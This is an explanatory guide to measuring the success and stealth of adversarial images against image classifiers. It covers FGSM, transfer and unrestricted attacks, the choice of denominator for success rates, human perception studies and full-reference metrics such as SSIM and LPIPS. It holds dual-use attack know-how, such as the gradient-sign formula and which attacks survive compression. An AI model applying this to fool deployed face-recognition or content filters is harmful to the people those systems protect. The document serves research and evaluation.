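# How to measure the quality and stealth of adversarial images

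## What an evaluation of adversarial images has to establish

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered so that a computer vision model gives a wrong output for it, while people still see what was in the unaltered picture, called the original. Researchers make adversarial images to learn how far they can trust a model and what an attacker could do to a face-recognition gate or a content filter. A paper that presents a new attack usually reports how often the model erred and says that people would not notice the alteration. The error rate is fairly easy to check, but the claim about people is harder because it can mean several different things, and evidence for one meaning often doesn't support another.

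### One attack, and the terms that go with it

*Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, shows a typical case. The classifier VGG-19 recognises a photograph of a robin with 98.23% confidence. An attack then changes each colour value by at most 4 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, and VGG-19 misclassifies the result, although a person still sees a robin.

The attack is the fast gradient sign method, which comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. A classifier has a loss, a number that grows as its answer gets worse. The same calculation that trains the network can also show, for every colour value in the image, whether a small increase would push the loss up or down. The attack moves each value by a fixed amount ε in whichever direction pushes the loss up:

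$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here x is the original image, x′ the adversarial image, y the correct label, θ the model's weights and J the loss. Each input value changes by at most ε, but the small changes add up. For a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, Goodfellow and colleagues calculate that together they shift the output by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even when ε stays fixed. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs.

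A norm-bounded attack must keep its pixel changes within a fixed limit (a norm measures the size of a change). The most common limit caps the change to any one colour value. *Hide and Seek* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) rebuilt 20 attacks to see whether people notice them, and used a default limit of 8 of 255 levels.

Unrestricted attacks do not limit how much pixel values can change. *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018) describes an early and very simple one. It keeps each image's brightness and shifts the hue and saturation of all pixels by the same random amounts. If the classifier still gave the right answer, they drew new amounts, up to 1,000 times per image. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, the accuracy of a VGG16 classifier fell from 93.6% to 5.7%. The first try was enough for more than 14% of the images. The shapes do not change,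 so a ship is still clearly recognisable despite its odd colours.

Later attacks alter colours more selectively. One in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) uses a network that colourises photographs, so that the false colours follow the outlines of objects. It tinted a picture of a car blue, and the classifier labelled it a tench, a freshwater fish, possibly because the blue resembled water. Other unrestricted attacks re-render the whole picture with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step.

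The victim model is the one whose errors count as successes. An attacker with full access to it can compute the alteration from its gradients. An attacker without that access computes the alteration on a surrogate model and applies it to the victim. This often works, since networks with different designs or different training data frequently misread the same adversarial image, but the attack can be much weaker. In one experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues on handwritten digits, a network misread 89.4% of the adversarial images computed from its own gradients, but only 40.9% of those generated with a counterpart trained to resist the attack. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model was the victim and whether the attacker used a surrogate.

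A third network may be used for scoring. As an image passes through a trained network, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and images that the network treats alike produce similar lists. Some quality metrics compare these lists instead of pixels, and the network that supplies them is called the feature extractor. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), a framework for testing adversarial images on people, used a network called DINOv2 as its feature extractor. This practice assumes that a small distance between activations means a small difference to the eye. Goodfellow and colleagues recognized the difficulty in 2014, since adversarial images are exactly those that look the same as another image to people but that a network's representation places in a different class.

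### Four claims

An evaluation can set out to establish any of these:

- Error: the victim model gives a wrong output.
- Preserved content: people still see the same thing in the picture.
- Invisibility: people cannot tell the adversarial image from its original when they see both.
- Apparent authenticity: people who see the adversarial image alone take it for an unmodified image.

Papers tend to group everything after the first under "imperceptible" or "quality". Guo and colleagues define imperceptibility as how hard it is for people to detect the perturbation, which sounds like invisibility. They then list four scores for it. Three of them (PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS) compare an image with its original, while FID compares the statistics of two sets of images rather than individual pairs. Hosseini and Poovendran write that the perturbation in their recoloured images is "not visible" and explain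 this as the image being smooth and natural-looking, which is a claim about authenticity. Anyone who has the original can see that the colours have changed.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) already distinguished between attackers who must make an undetectable change, attackers who only have to preserve the content, and attackers who only need an input that looks real. In one of its examples, someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match illegally wants to get past a copyright detector. The viewers are on the streamer's side and will put up with cropping or a thick border, so the attack only has to cause an error and preserve the content. In another, someone who walks past a face-recognition camera while a guard watches needs a disguise that looks like an ordinary face. The guard has no original to compare it with,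 so the disguise only has to cause an error and look authentic.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system in which an attacker would need invisible changes, and found no compelling example. Liu and colleagues later described a possible case, though for a different kind of attack, in which the owner of a training set suspects tampering and can compare each suspect image with its clean copy. Most attacks on deployed models don't face this kind of inspection. Before deciding to measure invisibility, an evaluator should ask who will look at the images and what they will have to compare them with.

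Some of the claims support others. If people cannot tell an image from its original, they presumably see the same content in it, and if the original looked authentic, so does the copy. Beyond that, one claim rarely implies another. If an attack turns a cat into something people would call a dog, the model is not wrong to answer "dog". Hosseini and Poovendran exclude some images made by generative networks because the images look natural but may have changed class.

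An attack can also be invisible on an image that doesn't look authentic, because some originals already look fake. Liu and colleagues included MNIST-M, a collection of digits blended into patches of colour photographs. Participants who saw its unmodified images without other images for reference marked 48.8% of them as suspicious. An invisible attack on such an image would leave it looking just as suspicious as before.

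A pixel limit also doesn't guarantee that people will miss the perturbation. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, showed 330 people bird photographs one at a time and asked whether each was perturbed. People did poorly at limits of 1 and 2 out of 255. They spotted the perturbation more often than not at 4, and over 80% of the time at 8. Guo and colleagues call the perturbation of the robin above imperceptible, though its limit was 4.

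These participants had seen examples of altered images beforehand, and each survey mixed clean and altered versions of the same ten photographs, so a casual viewer would probably do worse. Still, a person who can spot the noise in a single image is unlikely to miss it with the original alongside. The limit can also rule out changes that people barely notice. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a person but, for most pictures, a large one by any pixel norm.

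### A recoloured photograph

An Instagram filter provides the clearest evidence that an image can seem authentic even when the alteration is visible. Liu and colleagues ran three experiments, mostly with computer science students. In the first, participants saw each altered image beside its original and said whether the two looked identical. In the second, they saw three clean images from the same collection, then judged single images as benign or suspicious. In the third, they made the same judgement without seeing the clean images first. One of the alterations was the Instagram filter, Nashville, which recolours the entire photograph.

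Participants noticed the filter 98.6% of the time when they saw the filtered image beside the original, but they noticed the same filter between 33% and 39% of the time in the two single-image experiments. People know that photographs come in many tints, so without the original for comparison, most of them had no reason to suspect that this one had been altered.

The filter was the trigger for a backdoor attack, in which the attacker tampers with the model beforehand so that it responds to that look. An adversarial image exploits a model that nobody has tampered with, but this difference doesn't matter to the person looking at the picture. Participants in the single-image experiments also flagged clean images, 12.46% of them with reference images and 23.70% without, averaged over all the collections. The filtered photographs therefore aroused more suspicion than untouched ones, so although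 most viewers accepted them, they were not indistinguishable from real photographs.

### SCOOTER's definition

Fazlija and colleagues found the usual descriptions of unrestricted attacks too loose to test and wrote a formal one. It starts from an original x with exactly one correct label, which the victim model f gets right. This keeps an attacker from taking credit for images that the model misread anyway, or for pictures where a second label would also be correct. An alteration that no pixel norm limits then turns x into x′, and x′ is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

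1. Semantic preservation: the label that people most often give to x′ is the one they most often give to x.
2. Attack success: f(x′) differs from that label.
3. Δ-imperceptibility: the expected human rating of perceived modification differs between altered and original images by no more than a tolerance Δ, or

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}[R_H(x')] - \mathbb{E}[R_H(x)]\,\right| \leq \Delta$$

In their study the rating R runs from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), and Δ is 0.2.

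Attack success is the claim that the model errs, and semantic preservation is the claim that the image keeps its content. Despite its name, the imperceptibility condition requires an altered image to look authentic, but does not require the alteration to be invisible. Raters saw one image at a time, drawn at random from real and altered ones, and a given rater might never see the original of an altered image. Leaving out invisibility is reasonable for attacks that repaint half the picture, but an attack could satisfy all three conditions and still be obvious in a side-by-side comparison.

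Altered images only have to look as real as other images from the same source. ImageNet, the photograph collection in the study, has plenty of old pictures with low resolution and awkward lighting, so an altered image with the same flaws should pass. The study averages ratings over all the images from an attack, so its verdict applies to the attack as a whole, and a few glaring failures could go unnoticed among many good images. Judging individual images requires enough ratings for each one. Ratings of modification also cannot establish semantic preservation, because testing that requires asking people what they see.

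All six unrestricted attacks in the study failed the imperceptibility condition. Natural Color Fool, which recolours regions of an image, made the victim model err on 92.2% of the images, but its images had a mean rating of −1.687, against 1.029 for the real ones. The best-rated attack, a diffusion-based method called AdvPP, reached −0.519 against 0.587. That gap is more than five times the tolerance, and AdvPP succeeded against the model only 8.1% of the time. Recolouring does not guarantee that an image looks authentic, since the Instagram filter's images mostly looked authentic to its viewers but Natural Color Fool's did not. Only ratings from people could have shown this difference.

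### What each kind of score takes as input

Studies with people are expensive and slow, so most papers report automated scores. These scores fall into three families, and the quickest way to see which claims a score could support is to look at its inputs.

A full-reference metric, such as PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS, measures how similar an adversarial image is to its original. LPIPS makes the comparison with a feature extractor. These metrics suit the invisibility claim, which also compares the two images, but not the claim of apparent authenticity, which concerns the adversarial image alone. For example, the Instagram filter had the worst PSNR of all the attacks that Liu and colleagues measured. That result is consistent with the 98.6% of people who noticed the filter beside the original, but it does not show that most people would accept the filtered image on its own.

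A no-reference metric, such as NIQE or BRISQUE, scores how natural or undistorted a single image looks. A viewer without the original also sees only one image, so the score could in principle stand in for that viewer's judgment of authenticity. But the metric cannot detect a change that still looks natural, such as a new color on a car that was originally red.

Distribution-level metrics score whole sets of images, so they can't assess an individual image. FID compares the statistics of two sets, while Inception Score uses only one. FID also ignores which adversarial image came from which original, so shuffling the images within a set doesn't change the score. It can measure how a collection of adversarial images differs overall from a collection of real ones, but that doesn't establish any of the four claims.

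No score in any family uses the victim model's answer or a person's label as input, so whether the model errs and whether the image keeps its content always need separate measurements. Each automated score in the table is a substitute for the human judgment beside it and needs to be checked against that judgment.

| Claim | Measurement that can support it | Automated substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Attack success rate on a named victim model, under a stated rule | None needed |
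| Preserved content | Labels that people give to the original and to the adversarial image | None in the three families |
| Invisibility | People compare the adversarial image with its original | Full-reference metric |
| Apparent authenticity | People judge single images, with real ones mixed in | No-reference metric |

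## Counting successful attacks

An attack success rate (ASR) is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. Papers differ on what counts as a success and which images count as attempts, so two attacks with the same ASR may have achieved quite different results.

For an untargeted attack, any wrong answer counts. *SAIPAS* (2025), a paper on attacks against radar-image recognition, writes out a common rule. The attempts are the images that the victim model f classifies correctly before the attack, and the successes are those that f gets wrong afterwards:

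$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{\#\{f(x) = y \ \text{and}\ f(x') \neq y\}}{\#\{f(x) = y\}}$$

A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong class t, so the condition for success changes from f(x′) ≠ y to f(x′) = t, which is much harder to meet. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested two attacks, MI and NI, that compute the alteration on a surrogate model. The untargeted attacks fooled undefended victim models between 31% and 87% of the time, but the targeted success rates stayed below 3%. The choice of target also affects the success rate, because some classes are easier to reach than others.

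When an attacker uses a surrogate model to alter images, success depends only on the victim model's output. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) defines transfer success as the share of adversarial images generated for one model that another model also misclassifies. This definition leaves unclear whether the total includes images that failed to fool the surrogate. Suppose an attacker alters 800 images, 600 of them fool the surrogate, and 300 of those 600 (and no others) fool the victim. The transfer rate is 37.5% of all attempts, or 50% if the attacker first discards the images that failed on the surrogate. Either rate is usable if the paper states which one it reports.

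### A thousand images

An invented example shows how much the choice of denominator can change the measured success rate. The victim model classifies 800 of 1,000 images correctly. The attack makes it misclassify 720 of those 800, and the 200 it already got wrong stay wrong. People then look at the 720 images and no longer see the original class in 120 of them.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
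|---|---|---|
| ASR on correctly classified images | 720 / 800 | 90% |
| Error rate on all images | (720 + 200) / 1,000 | 92% |
| Valid success on correctly classified images | (720 − 120) / 800 | 75% |

The error rate measures how the model performs under attack, which is useful to the model's owner. But it overstates the attack's success, because an attack that did nothing would still score 20% on a model that misclassifies 20% of unmodified images.

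Something close to this happens in the results of Zhao and colleagues. They chose 5,000 ImageNet photographs that four ordinary networks all classified correctly, so the ASR and the error rate are the same for those networks. They then used the same photographs on models with defences, which misclassified some of them even without an attack. One of these models had been through adversarial training, meaning that its training set included adversarial images with correct labels. It classified 77.8% of the unaltered photographs correctly, an error rate of 22.2%. The listed success rate against this model is 22.1% for PGD, a standard attack that repeats small gradient-sign steps, so the totals give no evidence that PGD had any effect. Another attack, GAP, scored 21.7%, slightly below the error rate without an attack. The same table lists the clean accuracy, so a careful reader can work this out,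 but someone who copies only the 22.1% into another paper will report successes that PGD probably did not cause.

The last row of the example depends on what "wrong" means. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) sets out three definitions from earlier work. A prediction is wrong under "prediction change" if it differs from the model's prediction for the original image, under "corrupted instance" if it differs from the original image's true label, and under "error region" if it differs from the altered image's true label. The three nearly coincide when the classifier is accurate and the change is too small to alter the true label, but an unrestricted attack can alter it. Valid success is the strictest count because it requires that people still see the original class and that the model predicts a different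 one.

Prediction change is the loosest criterion in practice. Zhao and colleagues had to use it for Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service with its own set of labels. They counted any change in the top label as a success, which would include a switch between two labels that both fit the picture. They also sent only 100 images per attack, which leaves a sampling margin of about ten percentage points either way, so the difference between PGD's 55% success rate and the 66% of a rival attack called SI may be due to chance.

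### What else moves the rate

The success rate depends heavily on the victim model. In the same experiments, PGD images computed on a ResNet-50 surrogate fooled DenseNet-121 79.6% of the time but Inception-v3 only 43.6% of the time, although both networks had classified every original correctly.

An attack's success rate also depends on its budget, the limit on how much it may change each pixel. CDA and GAPF are attacks that train a network to produce the alteration. With a limit of 16 of 255 levels, their success rates against DenseNet-121 were 99.2% and 99.6%, too close to show which was stronger. At 8 levels, GAPF still reached 93.5%, but CDA fell to 45.4%. When every attack in a table scores close to 100%, a tighter limit is usually needed to tell them apart.

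Some attacks query the victim repeatedly, so the number of queries is part of their budget. *Back in Black* (2021) compares such attacks and warns against comparing success rates across papers. The same run of an attack gets a different rate under each paper's definition of success. One paper may require only a misclassification, while another also requires that it happen within a fixed number of queries, or that the image stay within a given distance of the original.

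An evaluator who wants to judge the model rather than a particular attack should count an image as a success if any of the attacks fools the model on it, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends. If two attacks each fool the model on 60% of the images, together they may fool it on 60% to 100% of them, depending on how much the two sets overlap.

Rounding can undo an attack before the image reaches the classifier. Attacks usually calculate with real numbers, but an ordinary image file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255. If an attack changes a value from 120 to 120.4, rounding returns it to 120. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, found that rounding rarely mattered for changes of 10% of the pixel range. The CW attack makes much smaller changes, so the paper reports success only after rounding. *Walking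 on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) sets the same requirement because an attacker wants to publish an actual image, for example on the web. *DMS* (2024) uses the model's gradient to decide how to turn each value into a whole number, so that the saved file still fools the model. Evaluators can account for rounding by saving the image, loading it again and classifying the loaded copy.

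JPEG compression can do more damage because it removes the fine detail where many attacks hide their changes. *DASH* (Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that blends the outputs of several older ones. Against one adversarially trained model, CW and DASH had nearly equal success rates of 97.27% and 97.62%. After JPEG compression, CW dropped to 61.62%, while DASH stayed at 97.32%. In the paper's supplement, compression reverses the ranking of two other attacks on a ResNet-18 classifier. Sign Flip beat Sign Hunter by 95.27% to 85.00% without compression but lost by 26.68% to 58.95% with it.

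Nafi and colleagues drew 1,000 test images at random for each dataset and give no formula for their success rate, so its denominator may include images that the model misclassified even before the attack. Compression can also cause errors by itself, which may be why DI-FGSM, one of the weaker attacks in their table, did slightly better after JPEG compression (42.46%) than before (41.39%). To separate these errors from those caused by the attack, an evaluator can compress the original images as well and count as attempts only those that the model still classifies correctly.

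Processing an image disrupts an attack less when the attack's changes are large. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, 98.2% of the PGD images made with a pixel limit of 16 levels still fooled the classifier after random resizing and padding. They note that such defences work against much smaller perturbations. An evaluation that makes claims about a deployed system should therefore test images made at the evaluation's reported pixel limit, after putting them through that system's own resizing and compression.

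### Why a weaker attack can look cleaner

Papers normally report image quality as an average, and many average only over successful attacks. *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (2019) justifies this on the grounds that the amount of distortion "makes no sense for a failure". This is sensible for a single attack, but it biases comparisons between attacks, because each attack's average covers only the images it succeeded on.

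In another invented case, the victim correctly classifies 800 images, half of them easy to attack and half hard. Attack A succeeds only on the easy half and changes each image by 3 levels. Attack B succeeds on all 800, with changes of 2 levels on the easy half and 6 on the hard half. B makes the smaller change on every image that both attacks break. But A looks cleaner when the changes are averaged over successes, with a score of 3 to B's 4, only because B's average includes the 400 hard images on which A failed.

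The effect should be strongest for attacks that search for the smallest change that works, since they distort difficult images more. It should be weaker for attacks that always use up a fixed pixel limit, but the images they succeed on may still differ from the rest in ways that affect a quality score, for instance if they contain more texture to hide noise in.

Averaging quality scores over all attempts, including failures, introduces a different error, because an attack that barely changes an image and fails can still raise the average. Nafi and colleagues tested versions of DASH with one and two stages of blending. The one-stage images scored 98.48 out of 100 on SSIM, a measure of similarity to the original, against 94.59 for the two-stage images. But the one-stage version fooled the model only 72.85% of the time, while the two-stage version fooled it 100% of the time. The paper doesn't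 state which images the SSIM averages cover, so readers can't tell how much of the difference would remain on images where both versions succeeded.

The direct remedy is to compute the quality scores only on the images where both attacks succeeded. In the invented example, this gives 3 for A and 2 for B, which is the right order. These shared images will tend to be the easy ones, so the comparison should also report the counts, which here are 800 attempts for each attack, 400 successes for A, 800 for B, and 400 in common. Without these counts, an attack that rarely succeeds can look good on quality scores alone. The best-rated attack in the SCOOTER study, for example, succeeded only 8.1% of the time.

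A curve is more informative if the attack can be run at several strengths. For each amount of distortion, it shows the share of all attempts that succeeded with no more than that amount. Failures count as attempts but need no distortion value. At a distortion of 2 levels, B has succeeded on half of the images and A on none. At 6 levels, B has succeeded on all of them and A is still at half. *Smooth Adversarial Examples* uses such curves to compare fixed-distortion attacks with attacks that minimise distortion. It runs each fixed-distortion attack at several distortion limits and keeps the smallest distortion that worked for each image.

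### Twenty-three attacks under equal settings

Unequal settings can also change which attack appears better. In *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Petrov and Hospedales (2019) tried to compare transfer attacks fairly by clipping their changes to a common pixel limit and using SSIM to compare the results. Zhao and colleagues made a much larger comparison, of 23 attacks in five families, in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (first version 2022; journal version 2026, in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence*). They judged that only about half of the earlier comparisons between transfer attacks were fair.

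Their clearest example concerns attacks that randomly alter the image before computing each gradient, so that the result depends less on quirks of the surrogate. DI (2019) resizes and pads the image, and VT (2021) adds noise to it. Both can use several altered copies per step, and more copies improve transfer but require more computation. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the victim, DI succeeded 76.46% of the time and VT 68.62% when each used 20 copies. DI with one copy succeeded 65.38% of the time, so comparing that result with VT's makes the newer method look better only because it used more copies.

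The number of steps can also make a comparison unfair. Attacks that carry over momentum from earlier steps, such as MI and NI, peak within about ten steps, and further steps can make them worse at fooling the victim model. Most other step-by-step attacks need more, and the study gave them 50. If every attack stops at ten steps, the momentum attacks have an advantage. Plotting success against the number of steps shows whether each attack ran long enough.

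The study also held every attack to the same limit of 16 levels and measured how much the images differed from their originals. Almost all 23 attacks did worse than plain PGD on the five similarity and quality scores, and some did far worse. A pixel limit caps the largest change but doesn't control how many values reach the cap. PSNR, a score based on the average squared pixel change, was 28.1 for PGD and 24.2 for CDA. Those scores correspond to a typical change of about 10 levels for PGD and almost 16 for CDA, so CDA changed nearly every value by the maximum allowed.

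Zhao and colleagues conclude that stealth may be at odds with transferability. This holds at the extremes, since the attacks that train a generator were among the most successful and the least faithful to the originals. But DI transferred much better than PGD with almost no loss in SSIM. Its success rate on DenseNet-121 was 99.0%, against 79.6% for PGD, while its SSIM was 0.713, against 0.714.

Attacks under the same limit also leave recognisable traces. A network trained on 400 images from each of the 24 methods (the 23 and PGD) identified the method behind a new image 60.43% of the time, compared with about 4% by guessing. The victim model classified almost all of CDA's images as "harp", a pattern an operator might notice without looking at the images.

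Ten graduate students who knew about adversarial images then judged 3,000 pairs of altered images made from ten originals. For each pair, they chose the image with the higher visual quality or called the two similar. They rated the generator-based attacks lowest, in line with the automated scores. Because they compared altered images only with each other and not with the originals, their answers rank the attacks but don't show whether any of them was invisible.

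## Comparing each adversarial image with its original

A full-reference metric takes an original x and its adversarial image x′ and returns one number for how much they differ. Norms, MSE and PSNR summarise the changes to individual pixel values. SSIM compares small neighbourhoods, CIEDE2000 compares colours, and LPIPS and DISTS compare the activations of a trained network. These metrics can give sharply conflicting results for the same pair of images. The reasons are easiest to see in an example small enough to work out by hand.

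Here are three ways to alter a patch of 10 by 10 grey pixels, all at level 100 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Raising every pixel by 8 levels would make the patch look slightly lighter than the original. Raising a random half of the pixels by 8 and lowering the other half by 8 would give it a fine grain. Raising a single pixel from 100 to 180 would add a bright dot.

### Norms, MSE and PSNR

Let $d_i$ be the change to the i-th of an image's n values (a grey pixel has one value, a colour pixel three). The $L_p$ norm of the change is

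$$\|d\|_p = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} |d_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

*Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey of the field, lists three versions that researchers use:

- L0 counts the values that changed at all, however slightly. The formula breaks down at p = 0, so this one is simply a count.
- L2 is the square root of the summed squares, the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images. It can stay small when many pixels change a little.
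- L∞ is the largest change to any single value, however many values change. A limit of "8 of 255 levels" is a limit on L∞.

The mean squared error (MSE) is the squared L2 norm divided by the number of values. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the MSE on a logarithmic scale, in decibels:

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2 \qquad\qquad \mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

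A higher PSNR means a closer match. Halving the change to every pixel adds about 6 dB, and two identical images have an infinite PSNR. For a single pair of images, PSNR provides no information beyond MSE.

All three altered patches have an L2 of 80, an MSE of 64 and a PSNR of 30.1 dB. L0 and L∞ distinguish the dot from the other two, since it changes one value by 80 instead of 100 values by 8. But no norm distinguishes the even brightening from the noise, because norms depend only on the sizes of the changes, not their signs or positions.

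### SSIM

The structural similarity index (SSIM) was designed to come closer to what people notice. It slides a small window over both images, commonly 11 by 11 pixels with more weight on the centre. At each position it needs the mean of the pixels in each image (μ), their standard deviation (σ), and the covariance between the two images ($\sigma_{xx'}$), which is high when both are bright and dark in the same places. Three terms compare these statistics:

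$$l = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_{x'} + C_1}{\mu_x^2 + \mu_{x'}^2 + C_1} \qquad c = \frac{2\sigma_x\sigma_{x'} + C_2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_{x'}^2 + C_2} \qquad s = \frac{\sigma_{xx'} + C_2/2}{\sigma_x\sigma_{x'} + C_2/2}$$

The luminance term l compares average brightness, the contrast term c compares how much the pixels vary, and the structure term s compares the pattern of that variation. The constants keep the fractions stable when a window is very dark or very flat. For a scale of 0 to 255 they are C₁ = (0.01 × 255)² ≈ 6.5 and C₂ = (0.03 × 255)² ≈ 58.5. Multiplying the three terms gives the score for one window:

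$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_{x'} + C_1)(2\sigma_{xx'} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_{x'}^2 + C_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_{x'}^2 + C_2)}$$

The score for the whole image is the average over all windows. Identical images score 1, and a reversed pattern can make the score negative.

For the grey patch, treat all 100 pixels as one window with equal weights. The brighter copy has a mean of 108 and no variation, like the original, so only the luminance term matters:

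$$\frac{2 \times 100 \times 108 + 6.5}{100^2 + 108^2 + 6.5} \approx 0.997$$

The noisy copy keeps the mean of 100 but has a variance of 64, while the original has zero variance. The luminance and structure terms are both 1, so the SSIM equals the contrast term, 58.5 / (64 + 58.5) ≈ 0.48. The two images have the same PSNR, but one has nearly the best possible SSIM and the other has a very poor one.

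The same noise lowers SSIM much less on a busy surface. If the original patch were gravel with a standard deviation of 40 levels, its variance would be 1,600 and the noisy copy's would be about 1,664. SSIM would then be (3,200 + 58.5) / (3,264 + 58.5) ≈ 0.98. This roughly matches human vision, since noise is easier to see in a clear sky than in gravel.

One limit of SSIM is that it can give different changes the same score. The dot gives the window a variance of about 63, nearly the same as the noise does, so both have an SSIM of 0.48.

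### CIEDE2000

The metrics so far treat a colour image as three separate sets of numbers, or drop the colour altogether. CIEDE2000 is a formula for the difference between two colours as people see them. It first converts each pixel to a lightness, a chroma (how vivid the colour is) and a hue, then combines the three differences:

$$\Delta E_{00} = \sqrt{\left(\frac{\Delta L'}{S_L}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\Delta C'}{S_C}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\Delta H'}{S_H}\right)^2 + R_T\,\frac{\Delta C'}{S_C}\,\frac{\Delta H'}{S_H}}$$

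The divisors S depend on the colours being compared. For example, a given difference in chroma counts for less between two vivid colours than between two greys. The last term corrects for blues, where the eye's sensitivities to chroma and hue depend on each other. The full formula also has three factors for viewing conditions, all normally set to 1. As a rule of thumb, a difference of about 1 is just visible when two plain colours lie side by side.

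CIEDE2000 compares two individual pixels, so the pixel scores have to be combined into a score for the whole image. Some papers average them, and others take their L2 norm, which gives a much larger number. On the grey patch, only the lightness term contributes to the score. Grey levels 100 and 108 have lightness values of 42.4 and 45.6, which gives a score of about 3.0. Lowering the level from 100 to 92 gives almost the same score, so the average for the noisy patch is also about 3.0.

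| Score | 8 levels brighter | Noise of ±8 | One pixel up by 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| L2 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| L∞ | 8 | 8 | 80 |
| MSE | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| PSNR | 30.1 dB | 30.1 dB | 30.1 dB |
| SSIM | 0.997 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Mean CIEDE2000 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.3 |

### LPIPS and DISTS

LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, comes from Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. It takes an image classifier that somebody has already trained and uses it as a feature extractor:

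1. Run both images through the network and keep the activations of several layers. At each position in a layer there is a list of activations, one per channel, and each channel responds to a different kind of pattern.
2. Scale each list to length 1. After that, only the mix of patterns at a position counts, and not how strongly the network responds overall.
3. Subtract the two lists at each position, multiply each channel by a learned weight, and add up the squares.
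4. Average over the positions in each layer and add up the layers.

In symbols, with $\hat{y}^l_{hw}$ and $\hat{y}'^l_{hw}$ for the scaled lists at position (h, w) of layer l, $w_l$ for the channel weights and $H_l \times W_l$ for the size of the layer:

$$\mathrm{LPIPS}(x, x') = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \left\| w_l \odot \left(\hat{y}^l_{hw} - \hat{y}'^l_{hw}\right) \right\|_2^2$$

Identical images score 0, and larger values mean less similar images. The weights are learned from the choices of people who saw a patch of 64 by 64 pixels and two distorted versions of it, and picked the version closer to the original. The training set had about 151,000 such triplets with two judgments each. With the VGG network as feature extractor, training sets only 1,472 weights, one for each channel in five layers, and leaves the network unchanged.

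Zhang and colleagues chose small patches so that people would judge low-level similarity rather than what the picture shows. The distortions included noise, blur, colour shifts, warping, JPEG compression and artefacts of image-processing networks, but no adversarial perturbations. This omission matters because an attacker can also fool the network behind LPIPS, as Ghildyal and Liu (2023) showed in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*.

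DISTS (deep image structure and texture similarity) also starts from VGG activations, but it handles them much as SSIM handles pixels. For each channel j of each layer l, it computes means, variances and a covariance over the whole activation map instead of a small window:

$$\mathrm{DISTS}(x, x') = 1 - \sum_{l,j}\left(\alpha_{lj}\,\frac{2\mu\mu' + c_1}{\mu^2 + \mu'^2 + c_1} + \beta_{lj}\,\frac{2\sigma_{\times} + c_2}{\sigma^2 + \sigma'^2 + c_2}\right)$$

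Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of that map for the original, μ′ and σ′² are those for the adversarial image, and $\sigma_{\times}$ is the covariance between the two maps. The weights α and β are learned and add up to 1. The first fraction compares texture and the second compares structure. Two photographs of the same lawn with different blades of grass have similar channel means, so DISTS can rate them as close even though nearly every pixel differs. Ghildyal and Liu attribute this tolerance to the whole-map statistics and a blurring step inside the network. If an attack redraws grass or gravel, a low DISTS may therefore mean only that the new texture is of the same kind, and someone comparing the image with the original might still spot the difference.

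### Changes that the scores handle badly

Shuffling the changes among the pixels of an image leaves every norm, the MSE and the PSNR the same. Quan, Guo and Srivastava (2021), in *Towards Imperceptible Query-limited Adversarial Attacks with Perceptual Feature Fidelity Loss*, show why this matters with two noisy copies of one photograph. Both have a PSNR of 19.46 dB, which corresponds to a typical change of 27 levels. The noise in one copy is spread evenly and looks grainy, while the noise in the other follows the photograph's edges and textures and is hard to see. This is only one example, but it shows that noise can be much easier to see in one image than in another with the same PSNR.

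Their remedy is a weighted L2 distance that penalizes changes more in smooth regions than in textured ones. They tested it in existing attacks that search for an adversarial image by querying the victim model. In one of these, HSJA, the ordinary L2 version had the better PSNR after 12,000 queries (26.99 dB against 25.07), but the weighted version had the better SSIM (0.80 against 0.55). Which version ranks higher therefore depends on the score used. Quan and colleagues recommend reading the two scores together, because PSNR reflects the total amount of noise and SSIM reflects how well the noise fits the local pattern.

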